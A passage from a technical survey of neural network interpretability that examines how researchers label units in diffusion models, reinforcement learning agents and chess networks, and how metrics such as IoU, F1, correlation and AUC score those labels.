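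*ConceptPrune* (2024) removes concepts from Stable Diffusion by pruning neurons in its feed-forward layers. Data from the first ten of 50 steps were usually enough to remove a concept while keeping the objects. In *Unveiling Concept Attribution in Diffusion Models* (2024), removing one concept's parameters from other parts of the network also affected other concepts. A label based on a successful removal can therefore be incomplete unless the researcher checks what else changed.

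Much recent work on diffusion models labels SAE entries instead of neurons. *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning* (2025) compared the two in a large text-to-image model and found neurons generally less interpretable, although a few scored extremely well. In *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025) used the locations of active SAE entries to predict a scene's layout surprisingly well before the first diffusion step had finished.

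Even these features may be too small to control the image on their own. *DifFRACT* (2026) traces connections between features learned by a related method and uses those connections to choose groups of features to change. When a model tended to give an object its usual colour instead of the one in the prompt, changing these groups corrected the colour more often than changing the single feature for the requested colour. It also destroyed the object less often than changing groups of features chosen because they were active together.

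## Reading units in reinforcement learning agents

A researcher who wants to label the units of a reinforcement learning agent often has to define the concepts first. People already have words for the things in a picture of a kitchen, but an agent's input may be a list of eight numbers, and nobody has annotated which heights and speeds belong together as a concept.

A unit may also represent something that hasn't happened yet. An agent's actions affect what it encounters next, so its network can usefully store where the agent is heading or what it will do in five moves. To identify such a unit's concept, a researcher has to record what the agent does afterwards and compare that with the unit's earlier activations, because annotating the current state won't reveal it.

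Games make both problems easier because a program can compute concepts from the rules and log every move. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studies an agent playing the Game of Hidden Rules, where the agent has to work out a rule by seeing which of its moves the game accepts. The experimenter knows the rule, and so knows in advance which concepts the network should need.

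### Concepts from the agent's own value estimates

Jiang and colleagues studied an agent that plays LunarLander, a simulation in which a spacecraft must land on a pad. The state consists of the craft's horizontal and vertical position and velocity, its angle and rate of rotation, and whether each of its two legs touches the ground. The value V of a state is the agent's highest estimate of future reward across the possible actions.

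To turn a continuous quantity such as height into concepts, they cut its range where V changes most. A cut τ divides the N sampled states into a group L at or below τ and a group R above it. Its score is the *variance reduction*,

VR(τ) = Var(V) − (N_L/N × Var_L(V) + N_R/N × Var_R(V)),

where N_L and N_R are the sizes of the two groups. Suppose four states have heights of 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2 and values of 100, 90, 40 and 30. The variance of the values is 925. A cut between 0.4 and 0.8 leaves a variance of 25 in each group, so it scores 900. A cut between 0.2 and 0.4 leaves a variance of 0 in one group and 689 in the other, and scores 925 − ¾ × 689 = 408. The rule chooses the first cut and then divides the resulting groups in the same way.

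Jiang and colleagues divided each quantity into four intervals and treated each interval as one concept. They stopped at four because further cuts improved the approximation of V only slightly. For height, the cuts were at 0.52, 0.91 and 1.37.

These boundaries matter to the agent, while hand-picked round numbers might not. But the rule could miss a boundary between states that have the same value and require different actions. For example, a craft to the left of the pad may have the same value as one equally far to the right, although they need opposite engines. In this agent, the rule did place a cut near the centre, at −0.02. The names of the intervals are also a human addition. Jiang and colleagues call vertical velocities from −0.48 to 0.07 "stable hovering", but at −0.4 the craft is falling almost as fast as in the interval they call "slow descent".

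They then joined the concepts into formulas of up to five terms, using the same beam search as for image filters, and gave each neuron the formula with the highest IoU. Neuron 19's formula was "left leg down AND right leg down", with an IoU of 0.984. The neuron's activation is about 7.9 when both legs touch the ground, and the neuron switches off as soon as the craft lifts off.

Neuron 41 has an even higher IoU, 0.999, with this formula:

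((rotation at most 0 OR horizontal velocity between −0.34 and 0.48) AND NOT right leg down) OR horizontal velocity above 0.48 OR height above 1.37.

The last boundary is uncertain, since Jiang and colleagues give it as 1.37 in their list of cuts and as 0.91 when they discuss the neuron. The formula doesn't support their interpretation of it as a detector of "high-energy" states, meaning great height or speed. A craft hovering just above the pad with no sideways motion also satisfies it, because its horizontal velocity is in the middle range and its right leg is off the ground. With the right leg up, the formula is false only if the craft is moving left faster than 0.34, rotating in the positive direction and below the top range of heights. "In the air" would be a much shorter label and might fit nearly as well.

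A high IoU can also come from large sets overlapping by chance, as with the lowest activation ranges of image filters. If neuron 41 were active in 95% of states, the label "always", which applies to every state, would score 0.95. Jiang and colleagues left out neurons active in fewer than 5% of states, but they mention no upper limit and don't report the share of states in which neuron 41 was active. Its formula very accurately predicts when the neuron is active, but it may explain little about what the neuron is for.

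The state in their second game, Blackjack, is already discrete, so it needs no cuts. It consists of the player's total, the dealer's visible card and whether the player has an ace that can count as 11. The player can take another card ("hit") or stop ("stick"), and loses by going over 21. The neurons they labelled feed directly into the estimates for these two actions, so the weights show what each neuron contributes. Neuron 28 is active mostly on totals of 17 to 21, with an IoU of 0.92. Its weight is 0.37 for sticking and 0.16 for hitting, so it correctly favours sticking.

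Neuron 60 shows the risk of reading too much into a formula. The formula that best matches it, with an IoU of only 0.60, is a total of 20 without a usable ace, or a total of 21 against a dealer's 10. The neuron's weights are −0.148 for sticking and −0.268 for hitting. Jiang and colleagues suggest that it lowers the agent's estimates in "almost-lost situations", but 20 and 21 are the best totals in the game. A simpler interpretation is that it lowers the estimate for hitting more than the estimate for sticking, which is sensible with such a hand.

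The formulas' average IoU fell steadily as Jiang and colleagues widened the network's layers, although every version learned the task. They think wider networks spread the same knowledge over more units. The drop in IoU is compatible with the finding that wider layers in an image classifier contain more distinct detectors, because the average fit can fall while the number of well-matched units rises. Jiang and colleagues chose their network of three 64-neuron layers partly for its good fit, so the examples come from an agent that was unusually easy to label.

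To check that the labels explain behaviour, the researchers changed the state and observed the neuron's activation and the agent's action. Neuron 5, the largest contributor to firing the left engine, responds mainly when the craft is to the right of the pad. When they changed the craft's horizontal position from 0.27 to −0.24, the neuron's activation fell from 4.00 to −4.48 and the agent fired the main engine instead. In Blackjack, changing the player's total from 20 to 14 switched off neuron 28 and changed the action from stick to hit.

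Jiang and colleagues regard this as causal evidence, but they changed the state and not the neurons, so it supports only the input claim. Moving the craft changes the activation of every neuron that depends on position, and any competent player would treat 14 differently from 20. The action might have changed in the same way without neuron 5 or neuron 28.

### Channels that follow the cheese

Mini and colleagues did intervene on units, in an agent that other researchers had trained to find cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the 5 × 5 squares at the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the corner. Using three distances, such as the number of steps to the cheese from the square where the routes to the cheese and the corner split, Mini and colleagues predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the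 agent would reach the cheese. Always guessing that it would reach the cheese was right 71.4% of the time.

A unit in this network could therefore represent the cheese, the corner, or whichever one the agent is pursuing. Mini and colleagues moved the cheese and looked at the activation maps of the 128 channels halfway through the network. In 11 channels, the positive activations moved with the cheese.

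They tested the label by replacing the activations of these 11 channels with activations from a different maze, which avoids the unnatural values that zeroing can produce. If the channels carry only the location of the cheese, the replacement should make no difference when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. Across 200 mazes, the replacement changed the most probable action where the routes split in 11% of cases when the cheese was in the same place, and in 40% when it was in a different place.

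The 11% suggests that the channels also carry other information about the maze. As a control, Mini and colleagues compared the cheese channels with 11 randomly chosen channels, measuring the average change in action probabilities over all open squares of 30 mazes. For the cheese channels, the change was 0.88% with the cheese in the same place and 1.26% with it in a random place. For the random channels, it was 0.60% and 0.54%. So only the cheese channels were sensitive to where the cheese was. Mini and colleagues concede that the effect is weaker than they would expect if their hypothesis were entirely accurate.

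They redirect the agent by editing a single activation in channel 55, one of the 11, to encode a false cheese location. They set the activation to +5.5, a value they had tuned on one maze, and the agent often ignored the real cheese. To measure how well this works, they computed the geometric mean of the agent's probabilities for the steps along the shortest path to the target. For three steps with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, the product is 0.216 and the score is its cube root, 0.6.

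In mazes of 13 × 13 squares, editing channel 55 alone gave an average score of 0.647 over all targets, and editing all 11 channels with a smaller value of +1.0 gave 0.695. Putting real cheese on the target worked better than either edit, so other parts of the network must also carry the cheese's location. The edits worked less well for targets far from the route to the top right corner, and the agent sometimes ignored the false location just as it sometimes ignored real cheese.

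That last failure suggests that the channels represent where the cheese is, and that something else determines whether the agent goes there. If they represented the agent's current goal, writing a location into them should have determined where it went. In another experiment that supports this interpretation, Mini and colleagues computed the difference that the presence of cheese makes to all the activations in the layer. Subtracting this difference usually made the agent behave as if there were no cheese, but adding it a second time didn't make the agent any more likely to go to the cheese. "Cheese location" is therefore a more accurate label than "goal", though the two are easy to confuse when an agent usually goes to the cheese.

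### Planned paths in Sokoban

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small grid of walls and floor. Boxes can't be pulled, so a careless push can make a level impossible to finish, and a good player has to plan. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) examines an agent with a convolutional network that is also recurrent, meaning it carries activations from one move to the next. The network has three layers of 32 channels, and each channel is a map of the level.

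Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 channels by hand and found that many store future moves. A high activation at a square in a "box right" channel means that when a box reaches that square, the agent will push it to the right. The table lists the groups of channels and the results of an experiment in which the researchers tried to change the agent's next action by altering a group's activations.

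| Group | Channels | What a high activation indicates | Agent took the new action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | The direction in which a box will leave this square | 86.3% |
| Agent movement | 10 | The direction in which the agent will leave this square | 53.2% |
| Combined path | 29 | Planned movement in two or more directions | not given |
| Next action, local | 4 | The next action, marked at the agent's square | 98.9% |
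| Next action, pooled | 4 | The next action, marked across the whole map | 99.7% |
| Objects | 8 | Mostly targets, sometimes boxes or the agent | not given |
| No label | 21 | No pattern that the researchers could discern | not given |

The near-perfect scores for the next-action channels are the least surprising, since the last part of the network computes the action from the pooled ones. The 86.3% for the box channels is more informative about planning, because those channels affect the action only through other channels. Taufeeque and colleagues attribute the low score for the agent channels to cases in which the agent was pushing a box, when those channels have no influence. They didn't exclude such cases.

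Taufeeque and colleagues call the first three groups, 59 channels in all, the path channels. If these hold the plan, erasing their memory should lower the agent's performance more than erasing the memory of the others. To test this, they set a channel's stored activations to zero at each step and let the network recompute them from the current picture, so that the channel still worked but couldn't retain anything from earlier moves. This lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6% for the 59 path channels and by 10.5% for the other 37. Part of that gap could reflect the larger number of path channels, so they also tried random sets of 37 path channels. This lowered the share by 41.3%, still much more than 10.5%.

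A second check gave the individual labels less support. Taufeeque and colleagues tried to predict each channel's activations with a linear regression on 17 features. Five described the current picture, such as the positions of the boxes, and 12 described upcoming moves in the four directions. The correlation between predicted and actual activations was 66.4% for box channels, 50.8% for agent channels and 48.0% for combined ones. Without the features for upcoming moves, it was below 20%, so these channels do depend on the agent's upcoming moves. But the channels with no label reached 40.2%, not far behind the combined ones, so the difference between labelled and unlabelled channels is less sharp than the table suggests.

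Taufeeque and colleagues treat these correlations as lower bounds, since simple yes-or-no features can't capture plans that form gradually or that the network later drops. Many of the maps are also displaced by one or two squares, so an activation at one square refers to a nearby one. An ordinary overlap score doesn't account for this, and could make a channel with a clear meaning look like a poor match for its concept. They therefore tried every shift of up to two squares and kept the one that fitted best.

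Several channels can represent the same direction because they cover different periods. Short-term channels predict moves up to about 10 steps ahead, and long-term channels predict moves from 10 to about 50 steps ahead. Suppose one box must cross a square moving right and a second box must later cross it moving down. A short-term channel stores the "right" move, and a long-term channel stores the "down" move. Once the first box has passed, the second move transfers to a short-term "down" channel.

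The weights between the channels support these labels independently of the activations. Some kernels extend a path forwards from the boxes by one square in the channel's direction, and others extend it backwards from the targets. Walls produce negative activations, which travel back along the path and erase it. Channels for different directions suppress one another, so only one short-term plan survives at each square. When Taufeeque and colleagues cut the connections between the "down" and "right" channels in a level with two equally good routes, both plans stayed active.

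This account also led to a way to repair the agent's planning on larger levels. The agent had trained on levels of 10 × 10 squares, and in much larger ones the activations along a path faded after 10 to 15 squares. It failed on one kind of zigzag level at any size above 15 × 15. Multiplying the weights that maintain the plan by 1.2 let it solve these levels up to 25 × 25. Knowing only that the path channels correlate with future moves would have given researchers little reason to try this.

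Taufeeque and colleagues examined four more networks of the same design to find out whether the channels were an accident of one training run. They labelled the channels automatically by testing how well each one predicted future moves at different distances. On the original network, these labels agreed fairly well with those assigned by hand, with an F1 score (a measure that penalises both missed and false labels) of 73.7% for the box and agent channels. The method found 28 to 36 such channels in each of the other networks, including short-term and long-term ones, and the kernels between them had similar patterns. The ablation and intervention results come only from the original network.

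Some of the agent's behaviour remains unexplained. It sometimes pushes one box part of the way, turns to another and then comes back, and the labels don't show how it decides when to switch. Moving an obstacle or the agent by one square can also change which plan it chooses, for no apparent reason.

### Chess concepts as directions

Researchers had earlier read plans from the same Sokoban network with linear probes, which are weighted sums of many channels. Changing activations along the probes for box movement redirected the agent in 82.5% of cases, and changing them along the probes for agent movement did so in 20.7%. Changing the channels themselves redirected the agent more often for both kinds of movement. Taufeeque and colleagues think the probes also gave weight to channels that only correlate with the plan. In chess, most of the evidence concerns combinations of units, and the evidence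 for single units is weaker.

AlphaZero, a system from DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing human games. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) asked whether its network still represents human concepts. One concept they tested was whether the player has both bishops, coded as 1 or 0. Others came from Stockfish, a chess program that at the time used human-written rules to score features such as threats and king safety, as well as the position as a whole.

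Each of the network's 20 main layers has 256 channels of 8 × 8 activations, or 16,384 numbers. For each layer and concept, McGrath and colleagues fitted weights w and a constant b to minimise

(1/N) Σ (w · z + b − c)² + λ(‖w‖₁ + |b|),

where z is the list of activations for a position and c is the value of the concept. The last term is a penalty that keeps most weights at zero. They measured the fit on new positions with r², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. As controls, they fitted the same kind of probe to the raw input and to random numbers.

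After the network had trained for 64,000 steps, Stockfish's overall score could be read from it after ten layers with an r² above 0.75. Some other concepts, such as threats, were easiest to read in early layers and much harder later, perhaps because the network had already used them and no longer needed them. A few concepts, many of them about pawns, could hardly be read from any layer.

A probe with a high r² may still not have found the concept it is named after. McGrath and colleagues found that White could capture Black's queen in all 12 of the positions where the probe for Stockfish's score most overrated White. Stockfish's scoring function doesn't need to account for such captures, because its search handles them, but AlphaZero's network apparently does account for them. The probe was therefore picking up an assessment that resembles Stockfish's score but differs from it systematically.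 McGrath and colleagues stress that a probe can't distinguish a concept from something that regularly accompanies it, and can't show that the network uses either.

A probe can also fit a concept imperfectly even when a single channel represents it fully. Suppose a channel is active at the opponent's queen whenever the player can capture it. The probe treats the channel's 64 squares as 64 separate numbers, and the penalty may lead it to keep only the squares where queens are often captured. It would then miss possible captures on the other squares. So these results don't rule out good single units in AlphaZero, but they don't identify any either.

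In a different chess network, single neurons had inconsistent patterns of activity. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, studied Leela Chess Zero, which plays at grandmaster level even without searching ahead. Three chess players rated, from 1 to 5, how consistent each unit's pattern of activity on the board was. MLP neurons averaged 2.05. Sparse features learned by separately trained replacements for the MLP blocks averaged 4.15, and those learned by replacements for the attention heads averaged 3.73. With only three raters the exact averages mean little, but the gap between neurons and sparse features is wide.

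Lin and colleagues could also check some labels by program because the domain was chess. One late feature marks the destination square of the move the model favours. When active, it is on the right square 99.2% of the time, and it is active for 78.7% of such squares. The matching feature for the move's starting square is right 88.0% of the time when active, but it is active for only 1.7% of starting squares, so other features must mark nearly all the rest.

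These methods all look for concepts that people already have, but Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, searched AlphaZero for concepts that chess players lack. AlphaZero explores many possible continuations before choosing a move. Schut and colleagues looked for a direction along which the network's activations are higher at every step of the continuation it chooses than in the ones it rejects, again using as few activations as possible. They tested the method on known strategic themes by pushing the network's activations along the direction for a theme. The network then solved more puzzles on that theme, provided the direction fit well.

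This search doesn't start from a list of words, so the concepts it finds have no labels. Schut and colleagues represented each concept by example positions. They kept a concept only if an earlier version of AlphaZero could learn it from these examples, which eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They then discarded concepts that human games could account for equally well. In the journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), they describe one of the remaining concepts as roughly "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board" and warn that such names oversimplify.

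They then tried to teach the concepts to four grandmasters. Each player solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. The share of moves that matched AlphaZero's rose from 0% to 42% for the first player, from 33% to 58% for the second, from 25% to 42% for the third and from 38% to 44% for the fourth. Each test had only 12 or 16 puzzles, so these gains amount to five, three, two and one more puzzles. All four players studied concept puzzles, so the gains could have come from learning the concepts, from general practice with AlphaZero's style, or from an easier second set.

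## Scoring a label against a unit's activations

Labelling methods are scored differently: Network Dissection uses overlap, Bills and colleagues use correlation, and MAIA's developers compare average activations. The same label can score well on one measure and badly on another, so interpreting a score requires knowing what kind of label the measure favours. All the scores in this section test the input claim, while testing an output claim requires changing the unit.

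### Two vectors and a metric

Oikarinen and colleagues showed that nearly all such scores fit one scheme, which they call NeuronEval. The values of f(x) on the probing dataset form an activation vector, the values of c(x) form a concept vector, and a metric combines the two vectors into one number. Evaluations differ in the metric, in where the concept vector comes from (human raters, existing annotations or another model), and in whether its entries stand for whole inputs, pixels or tokens.

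Their example is a unit that is active only on pets. The probing dataset has six pictures: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, so the unit's activation vector is (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0). The concept vector for "dog" is (1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0), and the concept vector for "animal" is (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1).

| Label | Share of active inputs that show the concept | Share of concept inputs that activate the unit | IoU |
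|---|---|---|---|
| pet | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 |
| animal | 3 of 3 | 3 of 6 | 0.5 |
| dog | 2 of 3 | 2 of 2 | 0.67 |
| cat | 1 of 3 | 1 of 1 | 0.33 |

For a unit that responds to pets, "animal" scores as well as "pet" on the share of active inputs that show the concept, so this measure favours labels that are too broad. The share of concept inputs that activate the unit favours labels that are too narrow, because "dog" and "cat" score as well as "pet". Of the three measures, only IoU scores "pet" higher than all the other labels.

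Papers call these two shares "precision" and "recall" but assign the names differently. Oikarinen and colleagues treat the label as a prediction of the unit's activity, so they call the share of active inputs that show the concept recall. Yan and colleagues treat the unit as a detector of the concept, so they call the same share precision. The same three researchers wrote both papers. Comparing published figures therefore requires checking the formula each paper uses.

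Most surveys of human raters measure only the share of active inputs that show the concept, because the raters see only the pictures that activate a unit most. This avoids having to label the rest of the dataset, but for a unit that responds only to pets, the label "animal" would score as well as "pet".

F1 is the harmonic mean of the two shares. For "dog", it is 2 × 0.67 × 1/(0.67 + 1) = 0.8. F1 always equals 2 × IoU/(1 + IoU), so the two scores rank labels in the same order, and a researcher can use either to choose one.

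### Removing and adding labels

Oikarinen and colleagues turned the pets example into two sanity checks for metrics. They start with a unit and the best available label for it, and then damage the concept vector:

- In the missing labels test, they remove each of the concept's labels with a probability of one half, which imitates a label that is too narrow.
- In the extra labels test, they add about as many labels again to randomly chosen inputs, which imitates a label that is too broad.

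A good metric should give the damaged vector a lower score. All scores were scaled from 0 to 1, and a drop counted only if it was larger than 0.001. A metric passed if its score dropped for more than 90% of units in both tests, on real units from vision and language models as well as on simulated ones.

Only five of the 18 metrics passed the tests: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, IoU and AUPRC. AUPRC gradually lowers the cut-off for counting a concept as present in an input, and averages the share of inputs above the cut-off that activate the unit. Correlation fell for 99.4% of the real units in the missing labels test and 99.9% in the extra labels test. Accuracy, the share of inputs on which unit and label agree, fell for only 24% and 70%.

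Most of the failures involve rare concepts. Suppose a unit is active on 10 of 10,000 inputs and its label fits perfectly. The table shows how the scores change when exactly half the labels disappear or ten wrong ones are added. AUC is the share of pairs in which the input with the concept activates the unit more than the one without it, counting ties as half.

| Metric | Correct label | Half the labels removed | As many again added |
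|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1 | 0.9995 | 0.9990 |
| AUC | 1 | 0.9997 | 0.75 |
| IoU | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| F1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Correlation | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Accuracy hardly changes because the unit and the damaged label still agree on the thousands of inputs where the unit is inactive and the concept is absent. If the unit were active on 5,000 inputs instead of 10, removing half the labels would lower its accuracy to 0.75. AUC hardly changes in the missing labels test because the five inputs that lost their labels are a tiny share of the 9,995 now counted as lacking the concept. The difference between average activations with and without the concept has the same weakness. IoU and F1 exclude inputs where the unit is inactive and the concept is absent, and correlation gives them little weight when the concept is rare.

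The errors in real labels aren't random, but this seems to matter little, since the results were almost the same when Oikarinen and colleagues replaced the random additions with real broader categories. The tests also cover polysemantic units, because a label that names only one of a unit's two concepts is too narrow.

Correlation usually fails to detect that a label is too broad if the researcher computes it on a mixture of top and random inputs, as Bills and colleagues did in their simulation score. Oikarinen and colleagues simulated this with 25 inputs from the top 0.2% and 25 random ones. If a concept occurs in one input in 1,000, doubling the number of inputs labelled with it mislabels about one in 1,000 of the others. The chance that at least one of the 25 random inputs is mislabelled is 1 − 0.999²⁵, or about 2.5%, and the score fell in 2.7% of the simulated cases. The sample contains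 plenty of inputs where a label that is too broad is right and almost none where it is wrong. This helps explain why *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* found low F1 scores for descriptions that GPT-4 had scored highly.

Passing both checks is a minimum requirement. Cosine similarity passes, but adding a constant to all of a unit's activations changes the score, even though the same inputs still activate the unit most strongly. Correlation avoids this by subtracting the averages first.

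Oikarinen and colleagues also compared the metrics on more than a million pairs of units and labels, mostly from output layers, for which they knew the right answers. They measured how consistently each metric ranked correct pairs above incorrect ones, with 1 as perfect. Correlation scored 0.88, cosine similarity 0.87, AUPRC 0.84, and IoU and F1 0.81. The share of concept inputs that activate the unit scored 0.80, even though it fails a sanity check. The wrong labels for an output unit may mostly name entirely different things, which are easier to detect than a label that is slightly too narrow. For hidden units, whose correct labels are unknown, the sanity checks are probably the better guide.

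### How precisely a sample determines a score

Researchers estimate the scores from a sample of inputs, and the error can be much larger than a fall of 0.0005, which would be enough to rank two labels if the scores were exact. Yan and colleagues calculated how large the error can be.

Take accuracy first, with 10,000 inputs, 1,000 candidate labels and a required confidence of 95%. For a single label, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that the measured accuracy is off by more than r to 2e^(−2nr²), where n is the number of inputs. The search compares all 1,000 labels, so the guarantee has to hold for all of them at once. Allowing each label a failure probability of 0.05/1,000 = 0.00005 keeps the total at or below 5%. Solving for r gives

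r = √(log(2/0.00005) / (2 × 10,000)) = √(10.6/20,000) = 0.023.

With 95% confidence, every measured accuracy is therefore within about 0.023 of its true value.

For AUC, the number of inputs with the concept matters as well. If ρ is the share of inputs that show the concept, the formula has ρ(1 − ρ)n in place of n. For a concept present in one of 1,000 inputs, this is 0.001 × 0.999 × 10,000, or about 10, and the margin becomes

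r = √(10.6/20) = 0.73.

This guarantee is too loose to be useful, since AUC only runs from 0 to 1. A label with a measured AUC of 0.95 could have a true AUC of 0.22, which is worse than the 0.5 expected from random guessing. Reducing the margin to 0.05 would take about 2.1 million inputs.

When a unit is rarely active, the 0.023 margin for accuracy is too wide to separate a perfect label from one that never applies. If the unit is active on one input in 1,000, these labels have accuracies of 1 and 0.999. For IoU, fewer inputs count towards n, and the margin is at most about 0.10 if the unit is active on 500 of the 10,000 inputs. That is narrow enough to separate a good label from a poor one, but not two similar ones.

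These are worst-case figures, and typical errors are smaller. In simulations with a concept frequency of 0.001, AUC still had much larger errors than IoU. But AUC did considerably better on the output units of a real classifier. The guarantee applies only to inputs from the same source as the probing dataset.

Yan and colleagues also propose reporting a set of possible labels instead of a single label. They create 100 new datasets, each the same size as the probing dataset, by picking inputs from it at random with repeats allowed. They run the labelling method on each dataset and count how often it returns each label. They then add labels to the set, most frequent first, until the set covers at least 95 of the 100 runs. If the method returned "bird" 60 times, "feather" 25 times, "branch" 12 times and "nest" 3 times, the set would be "bird", "feather" and "branch". For CLIP-Dissect, the 100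 runs added only about 30% to the computing time, because the network has to process each picture just once.

The table shows how often the most frequent label was chosen, and how many labels it took on average to cover 90% of the runs. ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt are convolutional networks, and ViT-B/16 is an image transformer.

| Network | CLIP-Dissect: top label | CLIP-Dissect: set size | Network Dissection: top label | Network Dissection: set size |
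|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 66.9% | 3.1 | 79.2% | 2.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | 51.2% | 5.9 | 91.3% | 1.3 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 53.7% | 5.6 | 27.8% | 7.0 |

A CLIP-Dissect label for a unit in the transformer would thus change in about half the runs, only because the sample was slightly different. A published list with one label per unit does not show this variation.

The sets are guaranteed to contain the right label only if that label is among the candidates and its true score exceeds every other candidate's by a fixed margin. The proof also assumes that the 100 runs are independent, although they all reuse the same pictures. Resampling also can't separate two concepts that always occur together, like the lung opacity and the hospital's marking in the pneumonia example. A small set shows that the choice of label doesn't depend on a few particular pictures, but the label may still be wrong.

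### Scoring with generated pictures

An annotated dataset may contain few or no examples of an unusual label. *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses an image generator to make about 50 pictures from the label, and compares the unit's activations on these with its activations on a control set of ordinary photographs. One score is the AUC. The other is the difference between the two average activations, divided by the standard deviation on the control set. If the unit's activations average 5 on the generated pictures and 1 on the control pictures, with a standard deviation of 2 on the control pictures, this score is (5 − 1)/2 = 2.

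The correct class names had average AUCs of 0.98 to 0.99 on the output units of four classifiers, and random class names had 0.44 to 0.49. Kopf and colleagues also compared labelling methods on hidden units. In a ResNet-50 trained on objects, Bykov and colleagues' method averaged 0.96, CLIP-Dissect 0.95 and MILAN 0.44. Bykov and colleagues' method has an advantage in this comparison because it chooses labels by AUC. MILAN is at a disadvantage because it produces labels such as "white areas", which are hard for the generator to draw. A low score can therefore mean that the label is wrong or that the generator failed.

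A label that is too narrow can also get a high CoSy score. Oikarinen and colleagues trace this problem to the concept vector, in which CoSy counts only the generated pictures as showing the concept, even though some of the control photographs may show it too. Suppose a unit responds equally to all dogs and to nothing else, and 10% of the control photographs show dogs. Generated pictures of dalmatians activate the unit more than 90% of the control photographs do and tie with the other 10%, so "dalmatian" has an AUC of 0.95, the same as "dog". CoSy fails the missing labels test for the same reason, and MAIA's comparison of average activations has the same weakness.

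Oikarinen and colleagues suggest using generated pictures only to measure the share of concept inputs that activate the unit. Human raters or a model could estimate the share of activating inputs that show the concept, and F1 could combine the two shares. The label "dalmatian" would then score badly for the dog unit, because most of the pictures that activate it show other breeds.

The choice of score can change which method ranks first. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to propose labels and an image generator to draw each one, then favours the labels whose pictures activate the unit most. This is close to what CoSy measures, and LINE's average AUC across six tests was 0.95, against 0.84 for CLIP-Dissect. Zaigrajew and colleagues therefore also computed the correlation between each unit's activations on real pictures and SigLIP's estimate of how well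 the label fits them. LINE still ranked first overall, but its average correlation was only about 0.05.

On the two scene classifiers, the order changed. LINE came first and CLIP-Dissect second by AUC, but both scored below Describe-and-Dissect by correlation. Describe-and-Dissect captions cropped parts of a unit's top pictures and has a language model summarise the captions. LINE's CoSy scores fell when it used a different image generator from the benchmark, but they stayed above those of the other methods. Its correlations hardly changed.

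### Asking people about more than the top pictures

Human raters could supply the concept vector for real pictures, but labelling all 50,000 pictures in a typical dataset would cost about $600 for one unit and one label. Raters also make mistakes. If a concept appears in 50 of the 50,000 pictures and a rater is wrong 23% of the time, the rater will wrongly report it in about 11,500 others. *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents ways to reduce both problems.

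To save money, they show raters mainly the pictures that should affect the correlation most. They use SigLIP to guess roughly where the concept is present, then combine this guess with the unit's activations to decide how often to draw each picture. They then correct for the uneven sampling. A picture ten times as likely to be drawn as under uniform sampling counts one tenth as much. Mixing top and random inputs without such a correction makes ordinary correlation fail the extra labels test.

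To handle mistakes, they estimate the probability that the concept is present given all the ratings. Suppose two of three raters say yes, each rater errs 23% of the time, and the concept is present in 5% of pictures. The probability is

(0.77² × 0.23 × 0.05) / (0.77² × 0.23 × 0.05 + 0.23² × 0.77 × 0.95) = 0.15.

A majority vote would have counted the concept as present. If the starting probability from SigLIP had been 50% instead of 5%, the result would have been 0.77. Together, the two techniques cut the cost about 40-fold, and a study of 1,000 unit-label pairs cost $2,160.

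The study first compared eight methods automatically, with SigLIP in place of human raters, and selected five. The human comparison covered 100 units in each of two image classifiers, a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B/16. It used 180 pictures per unit, and three people rated each picture. The table gives average correlations, with the human results averaged over both networks. "Linear" means Oikarinen and Weng's weighted sums, restricted to one concept for a fair comparison.

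| Method | SigLIP only, ResNet-50 | SigLIP only, ViT-B/16 | Raters, starting from SigLIP | Raters, starting from 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, fitted with SigLIP | 0.241 | 0.297 | 0.213 | 0.114 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.190 | 0.185 | 0.146 | 0.098 |
| Bykov and colleagues | 0.187 | 0.134 | 0.132 | 0.081 |
| MAIA | 0.140 | 0.150 | 0.113 | 0.072 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.153 | 0.105 | 0.104 | 0.085 |
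| Linear, fitted with class labels | 0.179 | 0.270 | not tested | not tested |
| Network Dissection | 0.124 | 0.034 | not tested | not tested |
| MILAN | 0.092 | 0.019 | not tested | not tested |

The linear method ranks first in every column. According to *Beyond Top Activations*, this is because only the linear method is fitted to the whole range of a unit's activations. MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect use much larger language models but focus on the strongest activations, and their labels are often too specific.

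The size of the lead is less certain. SigLIP helped produce the winning labels and also provides the starting probabilities for the ratings. When every picture starts from a probability of 5% instead, the lead over CLIP-Dissect shrinks from 0.067 to 0.016 and is no longer statistically significant in either network. The version fitted with class labels doesn't depend on SigLIP for its labels, and it came second on the transformer but fourth on ResNet-50. The evidence that simple methods can match those built on language models is stronger than the evidence that any one simple method is best.

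Network Dissection's result on the transformer also shows that a stable label can be a poor one. In Yan and colleagues' resampling experiment, its labels for units in the same kind of transformer were the most stable, and the top label was chosen in 91% of the runs. Here its labels have an average correlation of 0.034. The two studies looked at different units, and the method was designed for activation maps, which these transformer units don't have.

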